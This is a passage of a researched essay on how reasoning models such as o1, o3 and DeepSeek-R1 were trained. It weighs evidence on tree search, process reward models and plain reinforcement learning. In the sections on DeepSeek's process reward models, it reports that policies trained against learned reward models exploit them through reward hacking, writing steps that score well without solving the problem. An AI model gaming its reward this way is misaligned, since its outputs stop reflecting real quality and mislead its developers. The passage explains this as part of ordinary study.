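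These failures make it very unlikely that o1-preview ran a systematic search with a reliable check at the end, since such a check would have rejected the impossible plans. They don't count against Kambhampati's version, in which learned and therefore fallible values guide the choice. A single long chain of thought would fail in much the same way. Kambhampati continued to compare o1 to AlphaGo, and the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's January 2025 podcast episode *Do o1 models search?* still describe o1 as probably using reinforcement learning similar to AlphaGo's.

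### How to get the test-time plot without a tree

By December 2024 Lambert had changed his mind. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) accuses OpenAI of deliberately leading people to think o1 searched, and tries to explain o1 with reinforcement learning alone. The main obstacle to that explanation was the right-hand plot. OpenAI obviously controlled how much compute it spent on training, and printing the two plots side by side suggested it controlled test-time compute in the same way.

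Lambert answered that no control is necessary. Researchers can sample the model many times on every problem, and some chains will be longer than others by chance. They can then group the attempts by length and plot each group's accuracy against length.

This takes some care, because harder problems also produce longer chains. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each, with these invented results:

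| Chain length | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average of the two problems | All attempts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 64 of 80 right | 1 of 10 right | 45% | 72% |
| Medium | 9 of 10 right | 3 of 10 right | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 10 of 10 right | 40 of 80 right | 75% | 56% |

On each problem, longer attempts do better. Averaging the two problems gives a rising curve, but pooling all the attempts gives a falling one, because most of the long attempts come from the hard problem. Lambert therefore asked for enough attempts at every problem. The method also assumes that longer attempts at a given problem are better, which may not hold, since a model that has gone wrong may ramble.

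OpenAI probably did have some control over how much computation o1 used. It said in its September post that, unless otherwise specified, it evaluated o1 at "the maximal test-time compute setting", which is hard to reconcile with a plot made only from natural variation. But a setting can be a limit on length or an instruction about how long to think, and Lambert mentioned a prompt of this kind as another possibility. When OpenAI released o1's successor, o3, in April 2025, it reported results at a high "reasoning effort" setting. So OpenAI may not have made the plot by sorting, but Lambert was right that the plot is no evidence of branching, because any method that turns more computation into more correct answers would produce the same line.

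Lambert also described an observation that counts against the earlier claim that a language model cannot recover from its own mistakes. The team behind Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, had run reinforcement learning with outcome rewards for longer than was useful. The model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times within a chain, without having been trained to do so with a tree or step scorer.

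### Does the gain from voting rule out search?

Some observers thought OpenAI's own scores showed that o1 does not search a tree when it answers. On the AIME, a vote over 64 samples (cons@64) beat a single sample by nine percentage points. They argued that if o1 already searched through many solutions before answering, its single answer should be at least as good as a vote among 64 unguided attempts.

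The conclusion may be right, but the argument for it is weak. Voting helps any system whose mistakes vary from one run to the next, whatever happens inside each run. A system that runs a full tree search might get a certain problem right 60% of the time, with its wrong answers scattered over many values. In 64 runs it would be right about 38 times, and the vote would almost always pick the correct answer. The comparison is also uneven because 64 samples use about 64 times the computation of one. A single answer could easily be less accurate than the vote even if it included a modest search.

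The argument also gives odd results on OpenAI's other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77.3% with one sample and 78.0% with a vote. On the biology questions, the vote did slightly worse, 68.4% against 69.2%. If the AIME gap showed that o1 doesn't search in mathematics, the biology scores would suggest that it might search in biology.

OpenAI's labels are better evidence than the gap. OpenAI said so when a scorer chose among 1,000 samples, and it described the contest system's selection procedure in some detail. It reported the 74% as the result of "a single sample per problem". That label would have been badly misleading if a hidden search had selected each sample from several branches.

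### What o1's developers said

The most direct statement came the day after the release, when the o1 team answered developers' questions online. According to a summary by the engineer Tibor Blaho, the team said that o1 is not a "system" but a model trained to generate long chains of thought before returning a final answer. Lambert heard the same thing and remarked that it "may not tell the whole story". The statement alone doesn't rule out an outside program that calls one model many times. Blaho also recorded that o1-mini, the smaller version, "can explore more thought chains" than o1-preview, which people who believe o1 uses search could cite.

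Three of the researchers were more specific in October, in OpenAI Forum's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Asked what it means technically for the model to think, Ahmed El-Kishky said that it spends computation trying different avenues within its chain of thought, "exploring within the context itself", meaning within the text the model is processing. By this account, the exploration happens inside the chain of thought rather than in an outside program. El-Kishky also said that how much computation o1 spends on a question was, for now, up to the model.

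Another speaker, Giambattista Parascandolo, described how the work began. After joining OpenAI in 2021, he asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it added 203 and 119 to get 322. Such prompts raised scores, but the chains of thought were unreliable and short, and researchers could find few written examples of people's inner monologue to train on. He said the solution was to let the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

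Noam Brown's account, in the Sequoia Capital interview, matters most because people had cited his hiring as evidence for search. He said that he and his colleagues wanted a model that could notice its mistakes and try other approaches, and that they discussed at length how to build one. At some point they decided to try letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and it began to backtrack and correct itself almost spontaneously.

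Hunter Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI working on mathematics, for which the team built various "bespoke systems". A model trained with the new method then scored higher on the mathematics tests than any of them. Lightman read its chains of thought and found statements that something was wrong and that it should take a step back. Lightman had never expected to see this from a model that only predicts the next token.

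Brown also contrasted o1 with AlphaGo. He called MCTS a form of reasoning that suited Go but failed in poker, his own earlier field, and said that o1's way of thinking for longer was general. He did not explicitly say that o1 uses no tree, and the interviewers acknowledged that the three could say only so much about how it works. Lightman did not explain what the bespoke systems were. They may have included tree searches, in which case OpenAI ran an unpublished comparison in which tree search did worse. Even so, it would be strange to describe o1 this way if it ran a tree search for every user.

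### Chollet on o3

The idea of search at answer time came back on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3 and its results on ARC-AGI. François Chollet designed this set of puzzles in 2019 to test adaptation to new problems. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-4o solved 5% of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

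Chollet thought that scaling up older models could not explain this jump. He proposed that o3 searches the space of possible chains of thought while it answers, "perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search", presumably guided by an evaluator model. His evidence was that a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars, which he attributed to the enormous number of paths the search had to explore. He said that he was speculating.

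Lambert replied the same day in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). No model could write tens of millions of tokens in one chain, so something was multiplying the text, but ARC Prize's sample counts already accounted for it. The token totals bear this out when divided by the number of puzzles and samples:

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | 56,000 |
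| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 56,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | 46,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 23,000 |

A chain of 56,000 tokens is long but possible, and DeepSeek was soon training R1-Zero on answers of up to about that length. On the semi-private puzzles, increasing the samples from 6 to 1,024, about 171 times as many, multiplied the tokens by 170. Independent chains would produce this proportional increase. In a tree, attempts share their opening steps, so the tokens per attempt should fall as the tree grows.

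Two details fit this account less well. First, tokens per sample fell by half on the public puzzles, and ARC Prize gave no reason. A shared tree, though, should have caused the same fall on the semi-private puzzles. Second, ARC Prize listed 1.3 minutes per puzzle for the six-sample setting. If that was the actual waiting time, each chain grew by about 700 tokens a second, which is very fast for a large model generating one token at a time. The figure may instead be an average over puzzles run in parallel.

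The table doesn't show how OpenAI turned 1,024 samples into one answer. Lambert assumed a majority vote, partly because SemiAnalysis had reported that o1 Pro, the more expensive version of o1, worked this way. OpenAI could also have used a learned scorer. Both methods count as search in the loose sense, though they don't require a tree.

The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese also said that the o-series models are still "just" language models, with true reinforcement learning added (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*). When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it attributed the model's progress to ten times more computation in training and ten times more in reasoning at answer time (*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, 2025). OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released model was not the version Chollet had tested.

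Chollet's post still includes its speculation about tree search. ARC Prize added notes to the post in April 2025, saying that the released o3 differs from the one it tested, and about prices as late as December 2025, but it has not added evidence for the speculation or retracted it.

### Did OpenAI use trees in training?

The computer scientist Sasha Rush gave the discussion a useful list in a lecture called *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. It names four suspects for how OpenAI might have trained o1:

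- *Guess and check*: the model writes many chains, a program checks the final answers, and the developer trains the model on the successes, much as in STaR.
- *Process rewards*: a learned model scores the steps and so guides the model towards better chains.
- *Search, or AlphaZero*: a tree search finds better chains than the model would write unaided, the model learns from them, and the cycle repeats.
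- *Learning to correct*: the model trains on chains that contain a mistake and its repair.

In a December 2024 Interconnects post, Lambert kept two of the four explanations, "guess and check" and "learning to correct", and rejected the others. Lambert answered "No" to the question of whether OpenAI used MCTS in training. Language doesn't divide into moves as a board game does, so it was unclear how a model could reliably produce one step at a time, branch, and have each branch verified. Lambert had no inside information and was arguing only from the difficulty of the method.

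Lambert's replacement also involves some branching. When a chain ends in a wrong answer, another language model finds where it went wrong and writes a new next step, and the original model continues from there. The old and new endings share a beginning, so they form a very small tree, without visit counts or values. Lambert also acknowledged that OpenAI might have used process rewards to make its earliest training examples.

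The most specific claim that o1 was trained with tree search comes from SemiAnalysis. In the free part of *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) agree that o1 does no search when it answers. They also report that OpenAI relies more on models that score outcomes than on models that score steps, despite its well-known paper in favour of the latter. Their account of o1's training is only for paying subscribers. According to the *Summary of SemiAnalysis o1 Reasoning Report*, it describes a system called "berry training", which uses Monte Carlo tree search to generate thousands of attempts at each of millions of problems, then prunes them with checking programs and outcome reward models.

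If that is accurate, o1 learned from trees. But most of the description would also fit a system that samples thousands of attempts and discards those that fail a check, without using a tree. The notes don't explain how the search selects a branch or estimates its value, which is what distinguishes MCTS. They are also loose with names elsewhere, crediting majority voting to a "GPT-4 Pro" that must be o1 Pro. Patel and colleagues also discuss "Monte Carlo roll-outs", in which a model completes a chain several times from an intermediate step to estimate how promising that step is. This is easy to mistake for MCTS but is not the full algorithm. Lambert thanked Patel and one other person for help with the sampling explanation of the test-time plot.

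We can't tell from o1's answers whether it was trained with tree search, because a developer can turn a search tree into a single chain of text. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers with sum 10 and product 21. A search tries 4 and 6 on one branch, gets 24, and then tries 3 and 7 on another, which works. The developer can join the branches into one text, such as "Try 4 and 6. That makes 24, which is too much. Wait, try 3 and 7. That makes 21." A model trained on many such texts will write a wrong attempt, a "wait" and a better attempt, just like a model that learned to do this from outcome rewards alone. A reader of Lambert's post suggested a version of this, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers and the developer writes a chain that starts with a worse answer and switches to the better one. A developer could also use trees only to estimate the value of each step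 during reinforcement learning, in which case the training texts wouldn't contain discarded branches either.

In Go, a network that has learned from search still plays much worse without it. Patel and colleagues rate AlphaGo at about 5,200 with search and 3,000 without, while the best humans are near 3,800. The loss could be smaller for a language model. Without search, AlphaGo's network had to choose its move in a single pass, but a model that writes a chain of thought can spend thousands of tokens trying one approach after another.

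OpenAI's denials, that o1 is "not a system" and is "just" a language model, describe what runs when a user asks a question, not how OpenAI trained it. The phrase "reinforcement learning" doesn't rule out tree search in training either, since AlphaZero was trained by reinforcement learning with MCTS at its centre. The developers' other comments suggest a simpler method without tree search. Brown called the approach "clean" and "scalable", Parascandolo spoke of the model developing its own reasoning, and Kaiser later described only making attempts, checking the answer and reinforcing what worked. But none of them has said publicly that OpenAI used no trees at any stage, for instance to make the first examples.

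OpenAI has a commercial reason not to say more. Brown compared publishing the raw chains of thought to publishing the model's weights, and a training recipe would be at least as useful to a competitor. During the OpenAI Forum talk, one of the company's engineers asked which approaches the team had tried that didn't work. The speakers said there had probably been hundreds of failures, too many to list, and named none.

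## What did DeepSeek try, and what does its report show?

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with results close to o1's. Unlike OpenAI, it named two methods that had failed during development, process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* describes both trials in a section of about a page, headed "Unsuccessful Attempts", and gives reasons for the disappointing results.

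Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that papers usually leave out failed attempts and seldom give the order of events. DeepSeek reported its failures and gave one clue to the order, placing them in the "early stages" of developing R1. This timing affects how much the failures show.

### From the preprint to the *Nature* version

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, on 17 September 2025, eight months after the original report. DeepSeek moved "Unsuccessful Attempts" from the main text to the supplement but changed only some citation details, so it added no scores or settings for the failed methods. It did add useful material elsewhere in the supplement. It disclosed that plain reinforcement learning had also failed on its smaller models, wrote that tree search could complement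 R1, and included an experiment that bears on why value models are hard to train on text.

The reported changes from peer review concern other matters. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to the referees by describing the model in less human terms and clarifying technical details, including its training data and safety. DeepSeek also told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, who had earlier guessed that o1 worked somewhat like AlphaGo, welcomed DeepSeek's openness but thought it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside its models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all*.

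### The tree search loop

DeepSeek took AlphaGo and AlphaZero as its models and wanted a system that would give better answers when it had more test-time compute. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, the procedure went as follows:

1. DeepSeek prompted the language model to divide its answer into parts, with a tag for each reasoning step. The tagged steps gave the search something to treat as moves.
2. It ran MCTS on a collection of questions to find answers. A value model, which DeepSeek had trained beforehand, guided the search at each step.
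3. It used the questions and the answers found by the search to train both the policy and the value model.
4. It repeated the search with the newly trained models, and so on.

This loop, like AlphaZero's, can only work if the search finds better answers than the policy would write on its own. AlphaMath, a 2024 system for mathematics, used a similar loop.

DeepSeek's policy may have learned from different data than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's network learned from how often the search visited each move. DeepSeek mentions only pairs of questions and answers, which suggests that its policy imitated the answers and learned nothing from the visit counts, but the description is too short to settle this. It also leaves out the rule for choosing a branch, whether the search used rollouts to complete unfinished attempts, and whether a program checked the answers before DeepSeek trained on them.

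DeepSeek ran into trouble when it tried to scale up the training, and it gives the size of the search space as one cause. Chess has a fairly well-defined set of moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, far faster than the number of possible chess games. So DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. This kept the tree manageable, but the model could then get stuck in a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours in the tree but worse than one the search never reached.

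For example, suppose the policy proposes the step needed to solve a problem one time in ten, and the search may add at most four continuations to a node. The chance that none of the four is the right step is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If so, the search can only compare those four, however many times it returns to the node. A limit of sixteen would reduce that chance to about 19%, but a full tree ten steps deep has about a million paths with four continuations per node and about a trillion with sixteen. DeepSeek doesn't say what limit it used or whether it tried several.

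The other cause was the value model, which guides every step of the search. Its errors directly affect which answers the search finds, and those answers then become training data. DeepSeek found it inherently difficult to train a value model fine-grained enough for this. It attributes AlphaGo's success to a value model that kept improving, and it could not reproduce that improvement with text.

"Unsuccessful Attempts" contains no measurements of the value model, but *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* provides some indirect evidence. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO, which relies on a value model. PPO computes the advantage of the token at position t, leaving out discounting, as

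$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here V is the value model's estimate of success from a given point in the text, r is the reward, which arrives only at the last token T, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ at 1, the estimates for all later points cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the estimate at position t. With λ at 0.95, the final reward's weight falls by 5% with each token of distance. For a token 100 places before the end, that weight is about 0.6%, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's estimates in between.

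PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a set of mathematics problems when DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model with λ at its usual setting of 0.95. When DeepSeek raised λ to 1, PPO came close to GRPO. Raising λ makes PPO rely less on the value model's estimates for unfinished text, so the improvement is what one would expect if those estimates were poor. This was one model on one kind of task, and a value model for PPO differs from one built for search.

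DeepSeek adds that long chains of thought make the problem worse. A model that reflects and revises may contradict its earlier text, so a half-finished answer is a poor guide to the final one. For example, a model that has just made a mistake may write "wait" a few lines later and go on to reach a correct solution.

DeepSeek concludes that MCTS can improve a model's performance at inference time when a pre-trained value model guides the search, but that repeatedly improving the model through its own searches remained "a significant challenge". DeepSeek had set out to make better use of test-time compute, but the failure it reports was in the training loop.

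### Process reward models

DeepSeek calls process reward models a reasonable way to guide a model towards better reasoning, and then gives three limits on their use.

One problem is that general reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps. A line of algebra is an obvious step, but if a model writes that it will test some small cases and then works through five of them, a developer could count one step or six. Another problem is that a person or a model has to judge whether each intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek says that models' labels may not be good enough and that people can't label enough steps for large-scale training.

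The last limit is reward hacking. When a learned reward model supplies the reward, the policy can raise its score by writing steps that the reward model rates highly, whether or not they help solve the problem. DeepSeek says this "inevitably" happens. The developer can keep retraining the reward model, but that takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek's evidence that process reward models "inevitably" lead to reward hacking comes from another kind of learned reward. The later, longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes a final round of reinforcement learning that taught R1 to be helpful and harmless on general requests. DeepSeek scored responses in that round with learned reward models because no program can check whether, say, a piece of writing is good. It found that longer training against these models could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the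 last 400 of 1,700 steps. This is a good reason to be wary of any learned reward in a long training run. But those models scored general responses, not steps in a solution, so the result doesn't show how quickly a process reward model would fail in mathematics.

*DeepSeekMath*, an earlier DeepSeek paper, however, found that GRPO did somewhat better with step scores than with outcome rewards. The two findings may be compatible, since a scorer can help until the policy learns to exploit it, and R1 was trained for much longer.

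DeepSeek also concedes that process reward models are good at reranking a model's best few answers and can assist a guided search. But in its experiments with large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

Later summaries sometimes turn this into a stronger claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says DeepSeek made its choice because tasks with checkable answers make process reward models "unnecessary", and because a model would not learn to correct itself if step rewards controlled its reasoning too closely. The first point goes beyond DeepSeek's claim that the gain didn't justify the extra computation. The second is a plausible guess, but it isn't among the three limits DeepSeek gives.

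### What worked: R1-Zero

DeepSeek got the result it wanted by dropping both methods. It started R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. The base model had no post-training, and DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in tags.

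The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the tags in the right places. DeepSeek used no learned reward model, for outcomes or for steps, because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. It trained the model on this reward with GRPO.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 steps. At 512 answers per step, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

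R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. No one had given it examples meant to teach this behaviour or used a search program to insert failed branches into its training texts.

The final AIME score depends on which version of the paper one reads:

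| Test | R1-Zero, January 2025 preprint | R1-Zero, later version | o1, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 71.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote | 86.7% (64 samples) | 86.7% (16 samples) | 83.3% (64 samples) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9% | 95.9% | 94.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 63.4% |
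| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1444 | 1843 |

The *Nature* supplement also gives 77.9%. The preprint's lower score may come from a point in training before the jump at step 8,200, but then it is odd that three of the other scores are identical in both versions. On either figure, R1-Zero was about as good as o1 at mathematics and clearly worse at programming.

R1 is a less clean test of plain reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, none of which used a search tree. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought and then ran reinforcement learning much as before. Next it had the resulting model write several answers to each of many questions, kept the correct ones, and trained on about 600,000 of these together with 200,000 examples of other kinds.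 Keeping only the correct answers is the "guess and check" method from Rush's list of suspects for o1. The last stage was the round with the learned reward models. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but its Codeforces rating rose to 2029.

People had inferred that o1 used tree search, or at least a model that scored each reasoning step, because it recovered so well from its mistakes. R1-Zero learned to do the same from outcome rewards, and reached o1's level in mathematics. OpenAI could therefore have trained o1 without tree search, although R1-Zero's results don't show that it did.

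R1-Zero's ability could have come indirectly from OpenAI. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. If o1 had learned from search trees and its answers had spread across the web, R1-Zero could have learned from the results of tree search without running a search itself. Another DeepSeek experiment provides some evidence against this. DeepSeek ran plain reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Alibaba had released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before o1, so the model cannot have learned from o1's answers, though its score was far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Lewis Tunstall, another of the *Nature* referees, who works at the AI company Hugging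 Face, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

### Was it a fair trial?

DeepSeek introduced its failed attempts by saying that they do not imply the methods are "incapable of developing effective reasoning models", and it kept that sentence in the *Nature* version. People often cite the paper as proof that tree search is useless for language models, which DeepSeek did not claim.

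The evidence would not support the stronger claim anyway. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek published the size of the model, the number of answers per question, the length of the run, and the scores at the start and end. It published none of these for the tree search. We don't know how many questions DeepSeek searched, how many simulations it ran on each, how many times it repeated the loop, or how much accuracy improved, if at all, before it stalled. We also don't know how the computation compared with that for R1-Zero. If the trial was small, tree search may just have needed a larger one.

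Plain reinforcement learning would have been on DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful attempts if the company had stopped after testing it on two models. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these first models had 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and that neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra length to reason better. DeepSeek then tried the same method on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and it produced large gains.

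The paper doesn't say which model DeepSeek used for tree search. DeepSeek dates these small-model failures to the "initial phase" of its work and the tree search to the "early stages", so it may have tried tree search only on models that were too weak for either method. In that case, model size could explain why one method succeeded and the other failed. Or DeepSeek may have run the loop on its largest model and seen it fail there, which would be much stronger evidence against tree search.

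Size alone cannot explain the small models' failure, since Qwen2-Math-7B also has 7 billion parameters and did improve. It had been trained on a great deal of mathematical text before the reinforcement learning. This earlier training seems to matter as well, so a failed trial of tree search on one small model would be weak evidence about how the method would work on another.

DeepSeek had already used tree search in a program for proving theorems. When it tried a fairly direct adaptation of AlphaZero's loop to general reasoning, it found the method hard to scale, and then got excellent results from something simpler. That gave developers deciding how to use their computing power in early 2025 a strong reason to try plain reinforcement learning first. It is weaker evidence about what tree search could do with a better value model or another way of dividing up the text.

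### What search could still add to R1

The later version of DeepSeek's report is more positive about search than its reputation suggests. It says that R1's chains of thought are sometimes not thorough or get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning, and that majority voting or MCTS can complement them, but it gives supporting figures only for voting. With one attempt per problem, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and a majority vote raised this to 86.7%. On 90.0% of the problems, at least one of 64 attempts was correct.

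Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the vote solved 26, and a perfect scorer choosing among the 64 attempts would have solved 27. A better selection method could therefore gain at most one more problem. To offer more than that, a tree search would have to solve one of the three problems that R1 missed in all 64 attempts, or match the vote with less computation. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with a single attempt.

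DeepSeek also tested whether an ordinary language model could catch up with R1 by making many attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the same 366 problems and averaged 711 tokens per answer, while R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers took about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, but barely improved its score on these problems. On the AIME, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

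DeepSeek argues that independent attempts don't build on one another, whereas a model writing a long chain of thought can learn from a failed approach. This is a fair criticism of voting, but it applies less to MCTS, which uses the results of earlier attempts to decide where to search next. DeepSeek gives no score for GPT-4o or R1 with a tree search.

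## Did other developers find the same?

Several groups were trying to match o1 at the same time as DeepSeek, and most of them also ended up with models that use no tree search. The groups that never tried tree search don't confirm DeepSeek's result, because they have no evidence that it fails. Only a few groups built a tree search and then gave it up, mainly because it was slow or hard to extend. Others reported that it worked, mostly with small models on mathematics problems.

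### Kimi k1.5 and later models without trees

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's. Moonshot used reinforcement learning on long chains of thought and stressed the simplicity of its method, which had no MCTS, value function or process reward model. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.2% on MATH-500, slightly above o1 on both, and reached the 94th percentile on Codeforces.

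Moonshot argued against using value functions. Suppose a model is halfway through a problem and could write either a correct next step or one with an error. An accurate value function would rate the erroneous step lower, so training would discourage it. But a model that takes the wrong step, notices the error and recovers is practising the trial and error it needs for long chains of thought. If only the final answer earns a reward, training reinforces the whole attempt, including the recovery.

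This was a hypothesis, and Moonshot did not report testing tree search. Kimi k1.5 is therefore a second example of a simple method reaching o1's level, but not a second failed attempt at MCTS. Mistral's June 2025 report on its reasoning model Magistral has a section on failed approaches, such as giving partial credit to programs that pass only some of their tests, but the section does not list tree search.

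ByteDance brought back the value model in April 2025 with a training method called VAPO. It trained the value model before the main run, so that the model's estimates wouldn't be useless at the start, and changed how credit is assigned in long answers. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for ByteDance's earlier method without a value model. VAPO doesn't build a search tree, but its results suggest that DeepSeek was too pessimistic about training value models on text, as Ilya Sutskever has also argued.

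### Groups that built a tree search and dropped it

A group led from Renmin University of China changed its mind about tree search within a month. In November 2024 it presented STILL-1, the system described in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Both the policy and the reward model were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each node in the tree added one complete logical step. To value a new node, the system had the policy finish the solution several times. It then prompted the reward model to judge whether each final answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The node's starting value was the average of these scores. Unlike DeepSeek, the group therefore needed no model that could judge unfinished text.

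The system did better than best-of-N with 100 samples on all four test sets, each of 500 problems:

| Method | MATH | GSM-Hard | OlympiadBench | College Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 58.3% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 39.0% |
| Best of 100 answers | 69.0% | 38.8% | 30.3% | 43.0% |
| Tree search | 70.8% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 44.8% |

On three of the four sets, most of the improvement came from drawing many samples and scoring them. On MATH, tree search solved only nine more problems out of 500 than sampling and scoring did. The group also gave its search a calculator to check equations and a bonus for answers that many rollouts reached, so the tree may not account for the whole difference.

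Training went less well. The group used the policy and the reward model to improve each other in turn, but in the second round the policy's score on MATH rose only from 58.3% to 58.5%, and its score on GSM-Hard fell from 38.5% to 36.3%. This loop did not test AlphaZero's idea, because the policy learned from ordinary samples that the reward model had ranked, not from solutions found by the tree.

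*Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (Min, Chen and colleagues, December 2024) explains why the group decided that this "might not be the correct path". Their reward model, trained on mathematics, did not work well in other fields. Tree search was too slow to be practical. Extra computation at answer time helped, but they had found no way to keep improving the model through training.

Min and colleagues also had new evidence about how reasoning models work, because DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had released early reasoning models whose full chains of thought anyone could read. They guessed from these chains that o1 writes its reasoning and its answer in one pass. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 3,900 chains collected from the two models, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Another version, trained on 1,100 of the collected chains and 1,800 that their own model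 had produced through repeated attempts at hard problems, scored 40.0%.

The new system reached 90.2% on MATH, far above the 70.8% of STILL-1. The comparison is unfair to tree search because the group had switched to a model four times as large, which scored 80.0% before any of this training, and had also used chains of thought from two strong reasoning models. The group had good practical reasons to change its method, but it did not test the two methods on the same model.

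In *O1 Replication Journey*, the first report of a project led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) used trees to produce training texts. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write several possible next steps at each point. A full tree would have grown too large, so they used beam search to remove weak branches. They first scored the steps with Math-Shepherd, an openly available model, but it performed poorly on hard problems. They replaced it with o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, the model they were trying to reproduce.

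A program then wrote out a correct path from each tree along with some failed branches, and GPT-4o edited the result into a smooth chain of thought. Converting trees into text this way might have hidden any use of search in o1's training. After Qin and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 327 of these chains, it solved 47.0% of the MATH test problems, compared with 38.6% when they trained it on only the correct paths from the same trees. With a different starting version of the model, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%.

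The failed branches were useful training material. The tree itself may not have been necessary, since the experiment did not include chains whose mistakes and corrections came from another source. Some of the benefit may also have come from o1-mini's judgements and GPT-4o's rewriting.

In the second report, also titled *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) still called tree search one of the most effective ways of producing long chains, but also expensive and slow. They switched to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters on tens of thousands of chains from OpenAI's model. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, one more than o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, points out that it had not outperformed the model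 it was trained on, o1-mini, which solved 21.

Huang and colleagues said they avoided tree search because of its cost, not because of low accuracy. They could avoid that cost because they had a finished reasoning model to copy, which OpenAI did not have when it developed o1.

### Reported successes before R1

*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) came closest to the loop that DeepSeek later tried. Chen, Liao and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-Base and added a small output layer that estimated the value of a partial solution. They used about 15,000 problems with known answers but no worked solutions. The model could run Python code as it worked.

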